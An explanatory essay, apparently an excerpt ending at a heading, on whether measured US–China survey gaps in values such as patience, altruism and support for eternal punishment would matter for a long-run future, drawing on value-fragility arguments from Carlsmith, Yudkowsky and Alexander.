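# How much a measured difference in population values changes the value of a long-run future

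## The question and the steps between a survey and a future

Researchers who ask people in different countries the same questions about values usually get different average answers. Americans and Chinese may differ, for example, in how much they prize individual choice or how harshly they would punish wrongdoers. Such differences bear on a speculative question that interests philosophers concerned with the very long run: if one society, with the help of advanced technology, came to shape the whole human future, how much would it matter which society it was?

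A survey gap is the difference between two populations' average answers. Researchers often state it in standard deviations (written *d*), which show how large the gap is relative to the spread of individual answers. The question is how much such a gap changes the value of a future that may last for millions of years, and there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other.

It is hard to tell how much a difference in survey answers matters for the long-run future. One of the researchers behind a cross-cultural survey reported some of its results in the comments on *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). About 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme and eternal punishment across several questions, compared with about 10 to 14 percent of Americans. The data are shaky. The researchers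 kept only 1,084 of some 2,980 participants after checks for attention and honesty, and the same researcher warned that online surveys are unreliable on such abstract matters. Even if the gap is real, it might mean almost nothing for the long run, because a minority of either size would lose a vote. But it might matter a great deal if minorities get to pursue their own projects and even a little deliberate torment makes a future much worse.

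This report uses the United States and China as its running example and assumes throughout that citizens' values determine the future. A US-steered future therefore follows what Americans value, and a China-steered future follows what Chinese people value, whatever either government wants. This is a large assumption. The CCP essay predicts that power in a CCP-led future would stay with one or a few leaders. It also points to Taiwan, which shares much of the mainland's cultural heritage but has democratic institutions and a far more liberal and pluralistic society, as a sign that the system of government matters more than "Chinese values". A contributor to another Forum thread, *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to …*, asks whether AI systems in either country would lock in the values of a few individuals. If rulers determine the future, a survey of citizens is weak evidence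 about the outcome, and the comparison becomes one between political systems. The report keeps the assumption in order to focus on the effect of the survey gap.

### The value scale

To ask how much better one future is than another requires a unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, build one out of gambles. Human extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. Any other future *F* scores *p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and probability 1 − *p* of extinction:

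*v*(*F*) = *p* when *F* is as good as (*p* × best feasible future, 1 − *p* × extinction).

A future can be scored by comparing it with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. In one possible future, a hundred billion people live happily and freely, bargaining has replaced war, and animals suffer very little. Someone who judges this future as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction gives it a score of 0.5. Someone who would need an 80 percent chance of the best feasible future to accept the gamble gives it 0.8, and someone who would need only a one-in-a-thousand chance gives it 0.001.

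The "best feasible" future on this scale is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a very well-informed observer would judge the odds, so it need not be perfect. "Extinction" means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. Futures worse than extinction score below 0. The scale assumes a moral view that can rank every pair of prospects and whose rankings obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some reasonable views do not meet these conditions, though many views that reject consequentialism (the doctrine that only outcomes determine right and wrong) do.

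Equal distances on the scale count equally, so a move from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as a move from 0.45 to 0.55. This gives differences between futures a concrete meaning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone scores a US-steered future at 0.7 and a China-steered future at 0.6. That person should regard a US-steered future as the better prospect even if it came with a risk of extinction, up to the risk *r* at which (1 − *r*) × 0.7 = 0.6, or about 14 percent. If the China-steered future scored only 0.01, the break-even risk would rise to almost 99 percent. (Judging a gamble to be the better prospect does not settle whether anyone may take it. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, one can think it very wrong to run such risks on other people's behalf.)

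Even small differences on this scale can matter when the scores are low. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers a case in which humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century and a future worth 0.1 if it does. Raising that 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing the 20 percent risk, since 0.8 × 0.125 equals 1 × 0.1. On those figures, a difference of 0.025 between a US-steered and a China-steered future would matter as much as removing that risk.

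### The evaluator

A future can only be scored by the standards of some evaluator, meaning a person or a moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a stylized case in which the same happy, free, solar-system-sized future scores 0.0001 on a view that values ever more flourishing without limit, and 0.8 on a view that sets a ceiling on how good things can get. They call demanding views like the first "fussy", because few futures come close to the best feasible one by their standards, and forgiving views like the second "easygoing".

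For the running example, the quantity of interest is therefore a difference relative to an evaluator *e*:

*D*(*e*) = *v*ₑ(US-steered future) − *v*ₑ(China-steered future).

An evaluator with typical American values will probably find *D* positive, and one with typical Chinese values will probably find it negative. Neither is mistaken about their own scale, because each is judging which future is better overall by their own values, not which would benefit their compatriots. The future that scores 1 may also differ between them.

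The two losses can also be unequal. Suppose one population wants every inhabited world to have at least one great library, while the other wants as many libraries as possible. The first population would be quite satisfied with the second's ideal future, but the second would be very disappointed with the first's.

An impartial evaluator gives neither population's values extra weight for being American or Chinese. The evaluator could apply their own moral view, such as utilitarianism, to both futures, or could average the American and Chinese scores. Averaging requires a further assumption about how to scale the scores. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 for every view treats the difference between those outcomes as equally large on every view. This scale is a convention, and choosing a different one can change which option scores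 higher.

Readers who doubt that there are objective moral facts can still use the scale. MacAskill suggests that they can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

Existing comparisons of the two countries mostly concern governments rather than citizens, but they show how much the judgment depends on the evaluator. The CCP essay, whose author is not American, first asks whether favoring the United States is merely selfish. Judging by fairly utilitarian standards, it concludes that average welfare under the CCP might be fairly high but that such a future would miss most of the value it could have had. It adds that anyone who values democracy, diversity or human rights for their own sake should think considerably worse of that future. By contrast, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post about which government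 should first have artificial general intelligence, finds no obvious reason to favor either side.

### Six steps from answer to outcome

Between a survey gap and a value of *D* lie at least six steps.

1. Measurement. Researchers observe a difference in average answers. It may reflect a difference in what people ultimately value, or something else, such as how they read the question.
2. Persistence. The gap has to last until lock-in, the point after which the values steering a civilization no longer change. Before then it could shrink, widen or reverse.
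3. Reflection. Each population may come to hold its extrapolated values, meaning what it would value after learning more, thinking longer and resolving inconsistencies. The two populations might converge on the same values, or nearly the same ones. They might also never get the chance: Moorhouse and MacAskill list, among the ways to lose most of the future's value, a first powerful generation that locks in its unreflective values.
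4. Optimization. The steering population searches many possible outcomes for those that score highest on its values. A wide search can expose disagreements that ordinary life hides. Today someone who thinks wellbeing is pleasure and someone who thinks it also requires knowledge and friendship both favor better health and education, but a civilization able to design new kinds of minds could produce endless bliss with no knowledge or friendship in it.
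5. Evaluation. An evaluator places the two resulting futures on the value scale. A large physical difference between them may be a small difference in value, and the reverse.
6. Trade. One population need not control everything. If the other keeps some resources or bargaining power, the two can exchange what each cares about less for what it cares about more, and recover some of the loss.

These steps can shrink the original gap or enlarge it. If the populations' values become identical before lock-in, or on reflection, the original gap has no further effect. But optimization can turn a small remaining difference into a very large one. A modest survey gap can therefore lead to a negligible *D* or an enormous one, depending on the steps in between.

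### Non-convergence and value fragility

According to an argument from discussions of AI risk, extreme optimization for slightly wrong values tends to produce a future with almost nothing of worth in it. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether this argument also applies between humans. People's values differ too, so one person's ideal future might be nearly worthless to another. Carlsmith separates two claims that are easily confused.

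Non-convergence is the claim that people who start with slightly different values will still hold at least somewhat different values after reflection. Value fragility is the claim that if someone with great power strongly optimizes the future for values slightly different from the evaluator's, that future will be worth little to the evaluator.

Either claim could be true without the other. People from many cultures might all arrive at the same values, yet any civilization that stopped slightly short of them would create something dreadful by those values. Or Americans and Chinese might disagree about how to balance family duty and personal freedom, for example, however long they reflected, yet each would find the other's ideal world very good. The table shows the four combinations for two populations that reflect and then optimize hard.

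| | Value fragility is true | Value fragility is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection does not converge | Ruinous. Each population's future is nearly worthless by the other's reflective values. | A limited loss. The futures differ, but each is still good by the other's reflective values. |
| Reflection converges | No loss from the initial gap, provided that convergence is complete. | No loss from the initial gap, and little loss even if convergence is slightly incomplete. |

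A small initial difference leads to disaster only in the top left cell. Someone who expects a catastrophe from a modest survey gap therefore has to defend both claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For instance, finding that Americans and Chinese would still disagree after long reflection would not show that either group would hate the other's future.

The condition in the bottom left cell is demanding. Carlsmith points out that the argument for value fragility, as usually stated, sets no obvious minimum on the difference in values that would cause ruin. If there is no minimum, "nearly the same values" is not good enough. Carlsmith describes the hope that humans would converge robustly as a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". But he does not endorse the bleakest reading. He thinks a great many people would steer the future far better than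 an AI that filled it with paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal.

The table gives losses as the two populations would judge them, and an impartial outsider may judge them differently. If the populations converge, *D* is zero for everyone, but an outsider could still dislike the future they both choose. In the ruinous case, an outsider whose values differ slightly from both populations' could find both futures nearly worthless, which would also make *D* close to zero.

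The general argument for value fragility also applies within a country, since an individual American does not have exactly the values of the average American. Carlsmith points out that, taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that each person can trust only their own values with the future, and perhaps only the values they hold at this moment. Anyone who rejects that conclusion but still fears a future steered by the other country needs to explain why differences between the two populations would ruin the future when differences within each population would not.

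## What a survey gap measures, and which gaps bear on the long run

Social scientists usually call a gap of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium, but these labels don't show how alike two populations are. At either size, most people give answers that are common in both populations, while the most extreme answers in a given direction come disproportionately from one of them.

### Overlap and tails

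Suppose that the answers in each population follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that both curves have the same spread. Measure everything in standard deviations, and put the average of the lower-scoring population at 0 and that of the higher-scoring one at *d*. The curves cross halfway between the averages, at *d*/2. The area that lies under both curves is the overlap. It consists of the part of the higher-scoring population below the crossing point and the part of the lower-scoring population above it. Each part has the size Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Therefore

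overlap = 2Φ(−*d*/2).

The two populations' distributions of answers overlap by 92 percent at *d* = 0.2 and by 80 percent at *d* = 0.5. If we draw one person at random from each population, the person from the higher-scoring population gives the higher answer with probability Φ(*d*/√2), which is 56 percent at *d* = 0.2 and 64 percent at *d* = 0.5. With no gap it would be 50 percent, so nationality is a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

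The result is different for extreme answers. The table shows the share of the lower-scoring population above each threshold, and how many times larger the share is in the higher-scoring population.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the lower average | Share of the lower-scoring population above it | Ratio of shares at *d* = 0.2 | Ratio of shares at *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
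| 1 | 16% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3 | 7.3 |

The ratio keeps growing because the height of the higher-scoring curve at a point *x*, divided by the height of the other, is exp(*dx* − *d*²/2), which rises exponentially with *x*. But the groups remain small. At three standard deviations and *d* = 0.5, they make up 0.13 percent of the lower-scoring population and 0.62 percent of the higher-scoring one.

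These ratios also depend heavily on the two spreads being equal. If two populations had the same average but one had a spread 10 percent wider, that population would have about 2.4 times as many people beyond three standard deviations, a larger effect than a gap of 0.2 in the averages produces. Real answers rarely follow a bell curve that far out, and someone whose view is more extreme than the top of a 0-to-10 scale can only answer 10. To study extreme views, it is therefore better to count the people who hold them than to extrapolate from two averages.

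### When averages matter and when extremes do

Assuming that citizens' values steer the future leaves open how they do it, and the answer determines which part of the distribution matters.

If the citizens of each country settle on a compromise near the middle of their views, the gap between averages is roughly the right quantity. Under majority voting, a larger gap can matter less than a smaller one. Suppose 30 percent of one population and 40 percent of the other favor some practice. The gap is about 0.27, but it has no effect because both populations vote the practice down. At 48 and 52 percent, the gap is only 0.1, but the two populations make opposite choices.

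Extremes matter more if individuals or small groups each control part of the future's resources and use it as they like. A practice that 2 percent of people want might then take up about 2 percent of the resources, and twice that if twice as many people wanted it. For most practices, this difference would hardly affect the future's total value, but it could affect it greatly if the practice is so bad that a little of it outweighs a lot of good.

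Even two people who give ordinary survey answers and agree about every situation they have ever met may disagree about extreme outcomes far outside human experience.

### Differences within and between countries

Carlsmith argued that anyone who fears a future steered by slightly different values should fear their compatriots too. The expected squared difference between the answers of two random people from the same population is 2, since each answer has a variance of 1. For two people from different populations it is 2 + *d*², which is 2.04 at *d* = 0.2 and 2.25 at *d* = 0.5. On this measure, a medium-sized gap (*d* = 0.5) puts two people from different populations only 12.5 percent further apart than two compatriots. Adding more questions with the same gap does not change the percentage.

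Comparing a person with population averages is more useful here, since no single compatriot would steer the future. A randomly chosen American's expected squared distance is 1 from the American average and 1 + *d*² from the Chinese average, or 1.25 at *d* = 0.5. Replacing the average Chinese view with the average American view would therefore leave four-fifths of the expected squared distance. This gives some support to Carlsmith's challenge, because if a squared distance of 1.25 is enough to ruin the future for this person, it is not obvious why 1 should be safe.

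This arithmetic counts every question equally, although a disagreement on one question could matter more for the far future than agreement on a hundred others. It also doesn't show how small gaps add up across questions. Differences between individuals largely cancel out in a population's average, but a gap between two populations' averages remains. Suppose two populations differ by 0.5 standard deviations on each of 25 unrelated questions. The combined distance between their averages is 0.5 × √25 = 2.5 standard deviations, which leaves an overlap of only 21 percent. Someone who saw all 25 of a person's answers could guess that person's population correctly about nine times in ten. Yet two people from different populations would, on average, be only 12.5 percent further apart, in squared distance, than two people from the same population.

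*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the Global Preference Survey, which measured six traits in about 80,000 people across 76 countries. These countries contain roughly 90 percent of the world's population. Gallup collected the answers in 2012 from nationally representative samples, including 1,072 people in the United States and 2,574 in China. The Chinese sample left out Xinjiang and Tibet, which hold less than 2 percent of China's population. The researchers calculated how much of the worldwide variation among individuals in these traits lies between countries.

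That share implies a typical gap between two countries. If total variance is scaled to 1 and a share *s* of it lies between countries, the squared difference between the means of two random countries averages 2*s*, and the variance within a country averages 1 − *s*. The typical gap is then about √(2*s*/(1 − *s*)) within-country standard deviations. The last column of the table applies this formula to the shares that Falk and colleagues report.

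| Trait | Share of variance between countries | Implied typical gap between two countries (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 0.56 |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 0.53 |
| Positive reciprocity (returning favors) | 12.0% | 0.52 |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Trust | 8.2% | 0.42 |
| Negative reciprocity (punishing unfairness) | 7.0% | 0.39 |

Between 86 and 93 percent of the variation in values is among people who live in the same country, and two countries chosen at random typically differ by around half a standard deviation.

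Part of the variation within countries is noise, because people answer carelessly or would answer differently next month. Noise makes individuals look more varied than they are but mostly averages out across a thousand respondents, so it understates the relative importance of differences between countries. Falk and colleagues show in an appendix that if a fraction *q* of the measured variance is noise, the true between-country share is the measured share divided by 1 − *q*. For risk taking, noise would have to make up more than four-fifths of the measured variance before differences between countries accounted for half of the true variance. Repeated measurements of the same people correlate at about 0.6, which suggests that noise makes up nearer two-fifths. Correcting for that much noise raises the between-country share for risk taking from 9 to 15 percent. If the patience questions are equally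 noisy, the share for patience rises from 13.5 to about 22 percent.

The same correction also enlarges the gap. Removing the two-fifths of the variance that is noise raises a measured *d* of 0.5 to about 0.65. Populations are therefore somewhat less alike than raw survey answers suggest, though most of the variation is still among individuals within each population.

### Whether an answer reveals a value

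Other kinds of error do not average out as more people are surveyed, because they move a whole country's answers in one direction. A translated word may be harsher than the original. People in one country may be more willing to choose the ends of a scale, or more reluctant to disagree with an interviewer.

Differences in circumstances can also look like differences in values. The Global Preference Survey measures patience partly by having people choose between money today and a larger sum in a year. When the researchers piloted these questions in 22 countries, some participants in places with high inflation said their answer would depend on inflation, or that they would always take the money now. Falk and colleagues therefore told respondents to assume that prices would stay the same. Without that instruction, a sensible reaction to unstable prices would have looked like indifference to the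 future. The pilot included only 10 to 15 people per country and nobody from the United States or China, so problems specific to those two countries could have gone unnoticed.

Trust raises a similar difficulty. The survey measured it by asking whether people assume that others have only the best intentions, and Falk and colleagues acknowledge that trust is at least partly a belief. Someone who moved from a dishonest town to an honest one might answer differently even if their values hadn't changed. A gap of this kind has no direct bearing on what a population would do with the far future, though it might affect whether it could cooperate well enough to do anything.

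Even questions meant to measure the same trait can give different results. The World Values Survey, another large international survey, measures long-term orientation by whether people name thrift as an especially important quality for children to learn. Across 60 countries, Falk and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between this item and the Global Preference Survey's measure of patience. The psychologist Geert Hofstede's measure of long-term orientation had a higher correlation, 0.44, but it makes Asian countries look considerably more patient than the Global Preference Survey does. For altruism, the correlation between the Global Preference Survey and the World Values Survey was 0.20. The choice of question could therefore change the size of an American–Chinese gap, and perhaps its direction.

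Statistical significance doesn't help much in judging whether a gap is large. With samples the size of the American and Chinese ones, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would be significant at the 1 percent level, yet the two distributions would overlap by 96 percent. About four-fifths of country pairs in the Global Preference Survey differ significantly at that level on any given trait.

### Which answers bear on a far future

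Many of the questions on which countries differ would stop mattering in a technologically advanced future. Americans and Chinese may disagree about whether grown children should take in their elderly parents, but the question arises only where people grow frail and care is scarce. A difference is more likely to matter in the long run if it concerns something people want for its own sake and could have much more of with better technology. Attitudes to punishment, to animals and digital minds, and to the size of a good future all seem to qualify. Patience and altruism may also qualify, depending on what exactly the questions measured.

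#### Patience

The United States scores unusually high on patience in the Global Preference Survey. Science Focus' *Top 10*, a ranking of the most patient countries, puts it third, behind Sweden and the Netherlands, with a score of 0.81 standard deviations above the world average. Our World in Data's *Which are the most patient countries in the world?* lists the same three countries in the same order and attributes the ranking to the survey. The Science Focus scores for the United States, Canada and Australia also average 0.73, the same figure that Falk and colleagues report for those three countries as a group.

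China is not among the ten most patient countries. The tenth, the United Kingdom, scores 0.54, so the American lead over China must be at least 0.27 on this scale. A lead of 0.27 is about 0.29 within-country standard deviations, which puts the overlap at no more than 88 percent. The gap may well be larger, because South and East Asian countries average zero. If China were typical of them, the American lead would be 0.81 and the overlap about 66 percent.

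This gap is probably weak evidence about the far future. The longest wait in the survey is 12 months. Respondents first choose between 100 euros today and 154 euros in a year (or sums worth as much relative to local incomes), and later questions raise or lower the second amount to find roughly where they would switch. A separate question asks how willing they are to give up something today to benefit more later. Both measures concern the respondent's own rewards. Someone could be impatient for money and still think that the happiness of people a million years from now counts as much as anyone's, and a careful saver could care about no one beyond their grandchildren.

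#### Altruism

The survey measured altruism by asking people how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would donate to a good cause, and how willing they are to give without expecting anything in return. Falk and colleagues report an average score of 0.26 for the United States, Canada and Australia together and 0.13 for the 13 countries of South and East Asia. This difference is small, and it is weak evidence about China in particular because the second group also includes countries such as India, Japan and Indonesia.

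Actual donations suggest a much larger difference. The essay on a CCP-dominated future cites a comparison of 24 major countries in which China ranked last for charitable giving, at 0.03 percent of GDP, compared with 1.44 percent in the United States. The essay gives this comparison little weight because the two countries' cultures and economies are so different. For instance, a family that supports its relatives directly may give nothing that counts as charity.

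Neither measure shows whom people would want to help. This may matter more than how generous they are, because a population could be very generous to its own members and help no one else.

#### Animals, digital minds and scale

If most inhabitants of the far future are digital minds, whether the people in charge care about such minds could matter more than anything else a survey could measure. Concern for animals is the closest present-day equivalent, since it also requires people to care about beings unlike themselves. The CCP essay gives its author's impression that Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to animals, but adds that American factory farming is also awful. The Global Preference Survey's twelve questions cover neither animals nor digital minds.

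They do not cover sensitivity to scale either, which is how far someone thinks that twice as many good lives are about twice as good. The question hardly arises in ordinary life, so two populations could differ on it without anyone noticing. In a future with room for trillions of people, whether a population would settle the galaxy or be content with a few pleasant planets depends on it. Asking Americans and Chinese about it directly would probably reveal more about the long run than asking them about saving money, although their answers might be unstable because few people have thought about it.

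#### Ordinary punishment

There is more evidence on punishment than on any other subject. The Global Preference Survey measured how willing people are to take revenge and to punish someone who treats them, or others, unfairly, even if doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. Of the survey's six traits, this one varies least between countries. The average is 0.02 for the United States, Canada and Australia and 0.11 for South and East Asia, a difference that would be hard to notice in daily life.

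Someone can want to punish a cheat and still want the punishment to stop. Punishment also usually has a practical purpose, such as deterring other cheats, which a very advanced society might achieve in other ways. For the far future, it matters more whether people want wrongdoers' suffering for its own sake, and without end.

### The eternal-punishment survey

The survey mentioned at the start of this report addressed that question directly. The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept 1,084 of them, or about 35 percent. (The total of 2,980 given earlier comes from a table of almost all participants before filtering.) To be included, people had to pass two attention checks, state that they had answered with complete honesty and give a plausible age. The researchers also excluded people who contradicted themselves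 about what proportion of all people deserve extremely happy lives and what proportion deserve unbearable pain forever. They counted the two answers as contradictory if they added up to more than 110 percent.

Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale:

- If hell does not exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
- The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.
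- The respondent would personally create such a system if they could.

Respondents counted as consistent endorsers only if they agreed with one of these statements, chose "Forever" (the last of 11 options) when asked how long the most evil people should suffer extreme pain, and answered that at least 1 percent of all people deserve unbearable pain forever.

The results fell into two groups of countries.

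| Statement | Consistent endorsement in the lower group | Consistent endorsement in the higher group |
|---|---|---|
| People should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

For the first statement, the lower group is the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and the higher group is China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The earlier figures of 16 to 19 percent for China and 10 to 14 percent for the United States are ranges across these statements. Taken at face value, they put China at the bottom of the higher group on the first two statements, at about 19 percent. China's higher figures compared with the United States are surprising if one expects belief in hell to drive such answers, since most people in China are atheists or agnostics and most Americans are Christians.

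If willingness to endorse eternal punishment follows a bell curve with the same spread in both countries, the midpoints of these ranges, 17.5 and 12 percent, imply a gap of about 0.24 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. If the 1,084 respondents had been split evenly among the six countries, with about 180 in each, the difference of 5.5 percentage points would have had a standard error of nearly 4 points, so chance could quite easily have produced it. This estimate is rough because the actual numbers per country were uneven (only 13 percent of the Pakistani sample met the criteria).

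The size of the gap also depends heavily on whether respondents must answer consistently to be counted. Among American and British respondents, 18 to 20 percent agreed with the statement about creating hell, compared with 51 to 57 percent in China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. On the same assumptions as before, those figures imply a gap of about 1 standard deviation between the United States and China, four times as large as the gap in consistent endorsement. In Pakistan, for example, 51 percent agreed with the statement, 25 percent both agreed and chose "Forever", and 10.5 percent met all three conditions. Some of those who agreed but did not meet the other conditions may have liked the idea of hell as a deterrent without wanting anyone to stay there.

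#### The objection about noise

One reader of the results doubted a figure suggesting that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58 percent of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. One of the researchers explained that the figure came from the unfiltered data, and that after filtering, a quarter of Chinese respondents gave an answer of at least 10 percent. The reader accepted the correction but inferred from the size of the change that the Chinese participants must have been less careful than the American and British ones, and that their remaining answers may still be noisier.

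Another of the researchers replied that they had designed the main measure so that people clicking at random would be very unlikely to meet its criteria. A simple calculation supports this. Someone answering at random would agree with a given statement three times in seven, choose "Forever" one time in 11, and almost always put the proportion at 1 percent or more, so about 4 percent of such people would count as consistent endorsers. Random clicking would therefore lower the figure for China, making the measured gap smaller than the true one. The researcher added that the results barely changed when the team included everyone who had failed the attention checks.

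The reply deals well with random clicking, but people can also be careless in a consistent direction. The researchers note that people who read quickly may treat every question as a chance to condemn evil and choose the harshest answer available. Such people would meet all three conditions. The test on the two proportions would not necessarily catch them, because someone who said that all people deserve unbearable pain forever would still pass if they answered 10 percent or less to the question about happy lives. The robustness of the result is also less reassuring than it sounds, because adding many random clickers should have pulled the share of consistent endorsers down toward 4 percent. If the share stayed the same, the excluded participants were probably not clicking at random, and they may have been either sincere or careless in the harsh direction. Response times for each question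 might have helped to tell the two apart, but the researchers had not recorded them.

Some evidence suggests that the answers reflect more than haste. Wanting to create hell correlated at 0.25 with a measure of sadism, and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several statements expressing ideological fanaticism. Results were similar, though somewhat less punitive, in a stricter sample of 748 people who were fluent in the survey's language and whose written comments showed serious engagement. These correlations are modest, and they do not show that anyone would act on their answer.

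The comparison between countries is further complicated by recruitment, since the American and British figures above come from users of Prolific, an online research platform, while the Chinese participants came through another platform, Positly. The choice of platform can change who answers. Among Americans on Prolific, 39 percent were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent in an American sample from Positly, which was much closer to the proportion in representative surveys. Part of the apparent difference between Americans and Chinese may therefore come from differences between the platforms' users.

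#### What the figures would imply

Suppose, despite all this, that the figures are right, that people would act on their answers, and that every citizen controls an equal share of the future. In either country, the share controlled by consistent supporters of eternal punishment would then be larger than the difference between the two countries' shares. Someone who thinks that even a little eternal torment would ruin a future should be alarmed by both futures, and has a weaker reason to prefer one to the other.

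If majorities decide instead, the outcome depends on which measure of support is more accurate. Consistent supporters would lose the vote in both countries. But more than half of the Chinese respondents agreed with the single statement about creating hell, compared with about a fifth of the Americans, so a vote on that statement alone would have passed in the Chinese sample and failed in the American one.

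## The argument that small differences ruin an optimized future

The argument for value fragility was originally about machines with goals quite different from human goals. Applying it to two populations as similar as Americans and Chinese requires further assumptions.

### Yudkowsky's thesis

The best-known statement of the argument is *Value is Fragile*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with risks from AI. Yudkowsky mostly states his conclusion rather than arguing for it, because he thinks a full defense would draw on about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts.

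1. Human values have many parts, and more than one of them is essential on its own. If just one of these were missing, the future would be worth almost nothing, even with all the others in place.
2. Human values came about through the accidents of evolution. They do not arise in all possible minds, and intelligence alone would not supply them.
3. Valuable things appear only because someone who values them acts to create them.
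4. A mind that lacks an essential value has no reason to add it later.
5. Therefore, a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the values that steer it derive in detail from human morals and from the standards by which people revise their morals.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with three imagined minds. One has nearly all human values but never gets bored, so it replays a single, highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, and has done neither. The last has every human value except the value of conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. (Yudkowsky is not sure that such a mind is possible.)

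Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not avoid endless repetition, because wanting novelty for its own sake is a human peculiarity. A mind that maximizes something only needs to explore until further searching is no longer worthwhile, and can then forever repeat the best option it has found. He would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thinks it would come about only if someone who wanted it, or something like it, were shaping the future.

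### What the thesis leaves open about people

The thesis says that a future must be shaped by human values to be good. If citizens' values determine the future, a US-steered future and a China-steered future both meet this condition. Carlsmith points out that meeting it can't be enough, because Stalin's values were human too. The thesis also leaves open which differences between people would be ruinous. Yudkowsky says that more than one possible loss would destroy all value, but that not every loss would.

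Carlsmith quotes a stronger claim that Yudkowsky makes elsewhere. Yudkowsky says that if someone began to alter an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI created from it would fall rapidly. This claim covers small changes in general, so it could apply to differences between people.

Some people already lack the values in Yudkowsky's examples. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of perfect experiences inside a simulation. He also knows a few people who link moral importance to consciousness much less closely than Yudkowsky does. If these people all kept their views on reflection, a future optimized for their values would be nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's standards. Such people presumably live in both the United States and China.

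### Extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. Its extremal version is the closest thing to a formal argument for value fragility that Carlsmith has seen. Applied to two populations, it goes like this:

1. Both populations' values rank familiar outcomes in similar ways.
2. Advanced technology makes possible a far wider range of outcomes.
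3. In this wider range, the two rankings are no longer correlated.
4. The steering population searches the whole range and picks the outcome that ranks highest on its own values.
5. By the other population's values, this outcome is therefore about as good as one picked at random.
6. A random arrangement of matter and energy is worth almost nothing.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Every possible world gets one score by American values and another by Chinese values. Among ordinary worlds, both scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at 0.9. One world in a million is strange. The scores of strange worlds also average 0, but their standard deviation is 10, and the two scores are unrelated.

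If the Chinese population picks the best of 100 random worlds, it will almost certainly pick an ordinary one, and Americans will like it nearly as much. If it searches a billion worlds, it will find about a thousand strange ones. The best of these will score about 32 by Chinese values, and the best ordinary world about 6, so the Chinese population will choose the strange one. Americans should expect it to score 0 by their own values, which is the average for strange worlds.

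The result depends on the scores being unrelated among strange worlds. If they had even a weak correlation of 0.2, Americans could expect the world the other population chose to score about 6.5. That is slightly more than the best ordinary world, but far less than the 32 they could have reached by choosing for themselves.

The third step is therefore the crucial one, and nobody has established it for human values in general. Carlsmith himself says the argument's supporters need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

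### Moral systems at the extremes

In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) gives a reason to expect a breakdown. He begins with a milder case. Arm strength and grip strength are closely correlated, but the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. This divergence is fairly harmless, because that person still has a very strong grip.

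People's concepts, such as happiness, can differ in a similar way. Finns rate their lives very highly, while Costa Ricans report more positive emotion. Someone who thinks of happiness mainly as life satisfaction will say Finland is happier, and someone who thinks of it mainly as positive emotion will say Costa Rica is. Both will agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They might agree on 99.9 percent of such questions and never notice that they mean slightly different things by the word.

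Alexander thinks moral systems diverge much further. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. He suggests they agree because each system was built to fit the same familiar cases. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would have everyone singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. The believer would regard the rats as an abomination, not as second best in the way that a strong grip is second best to a strong arm. Alexander therefore prefers to compare moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then branch off to opposite sides of the map.

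If he is right, even accurate surveys of values are a poor guide to the far future people want, because nearly all their questions concern familiar situations, where different values mostly lead to the same judgments. Two populations that give identical answers might want opposite far futures, and a difference of half a standard deviation in how readily people punish cheats might make little difference to the far future they want.

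The comparison also raises a problem for the idea that a population has a single best future. Alexander observes that he intuitively tries to follow several principles at once, so a future that perfectly satisfied one and violated another would repel him. Most people have probably never chosen among their principles as such a future would require. A population that optimized for one principle might create a future that most of its members would hate.

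### Carlsmith's extension to humans

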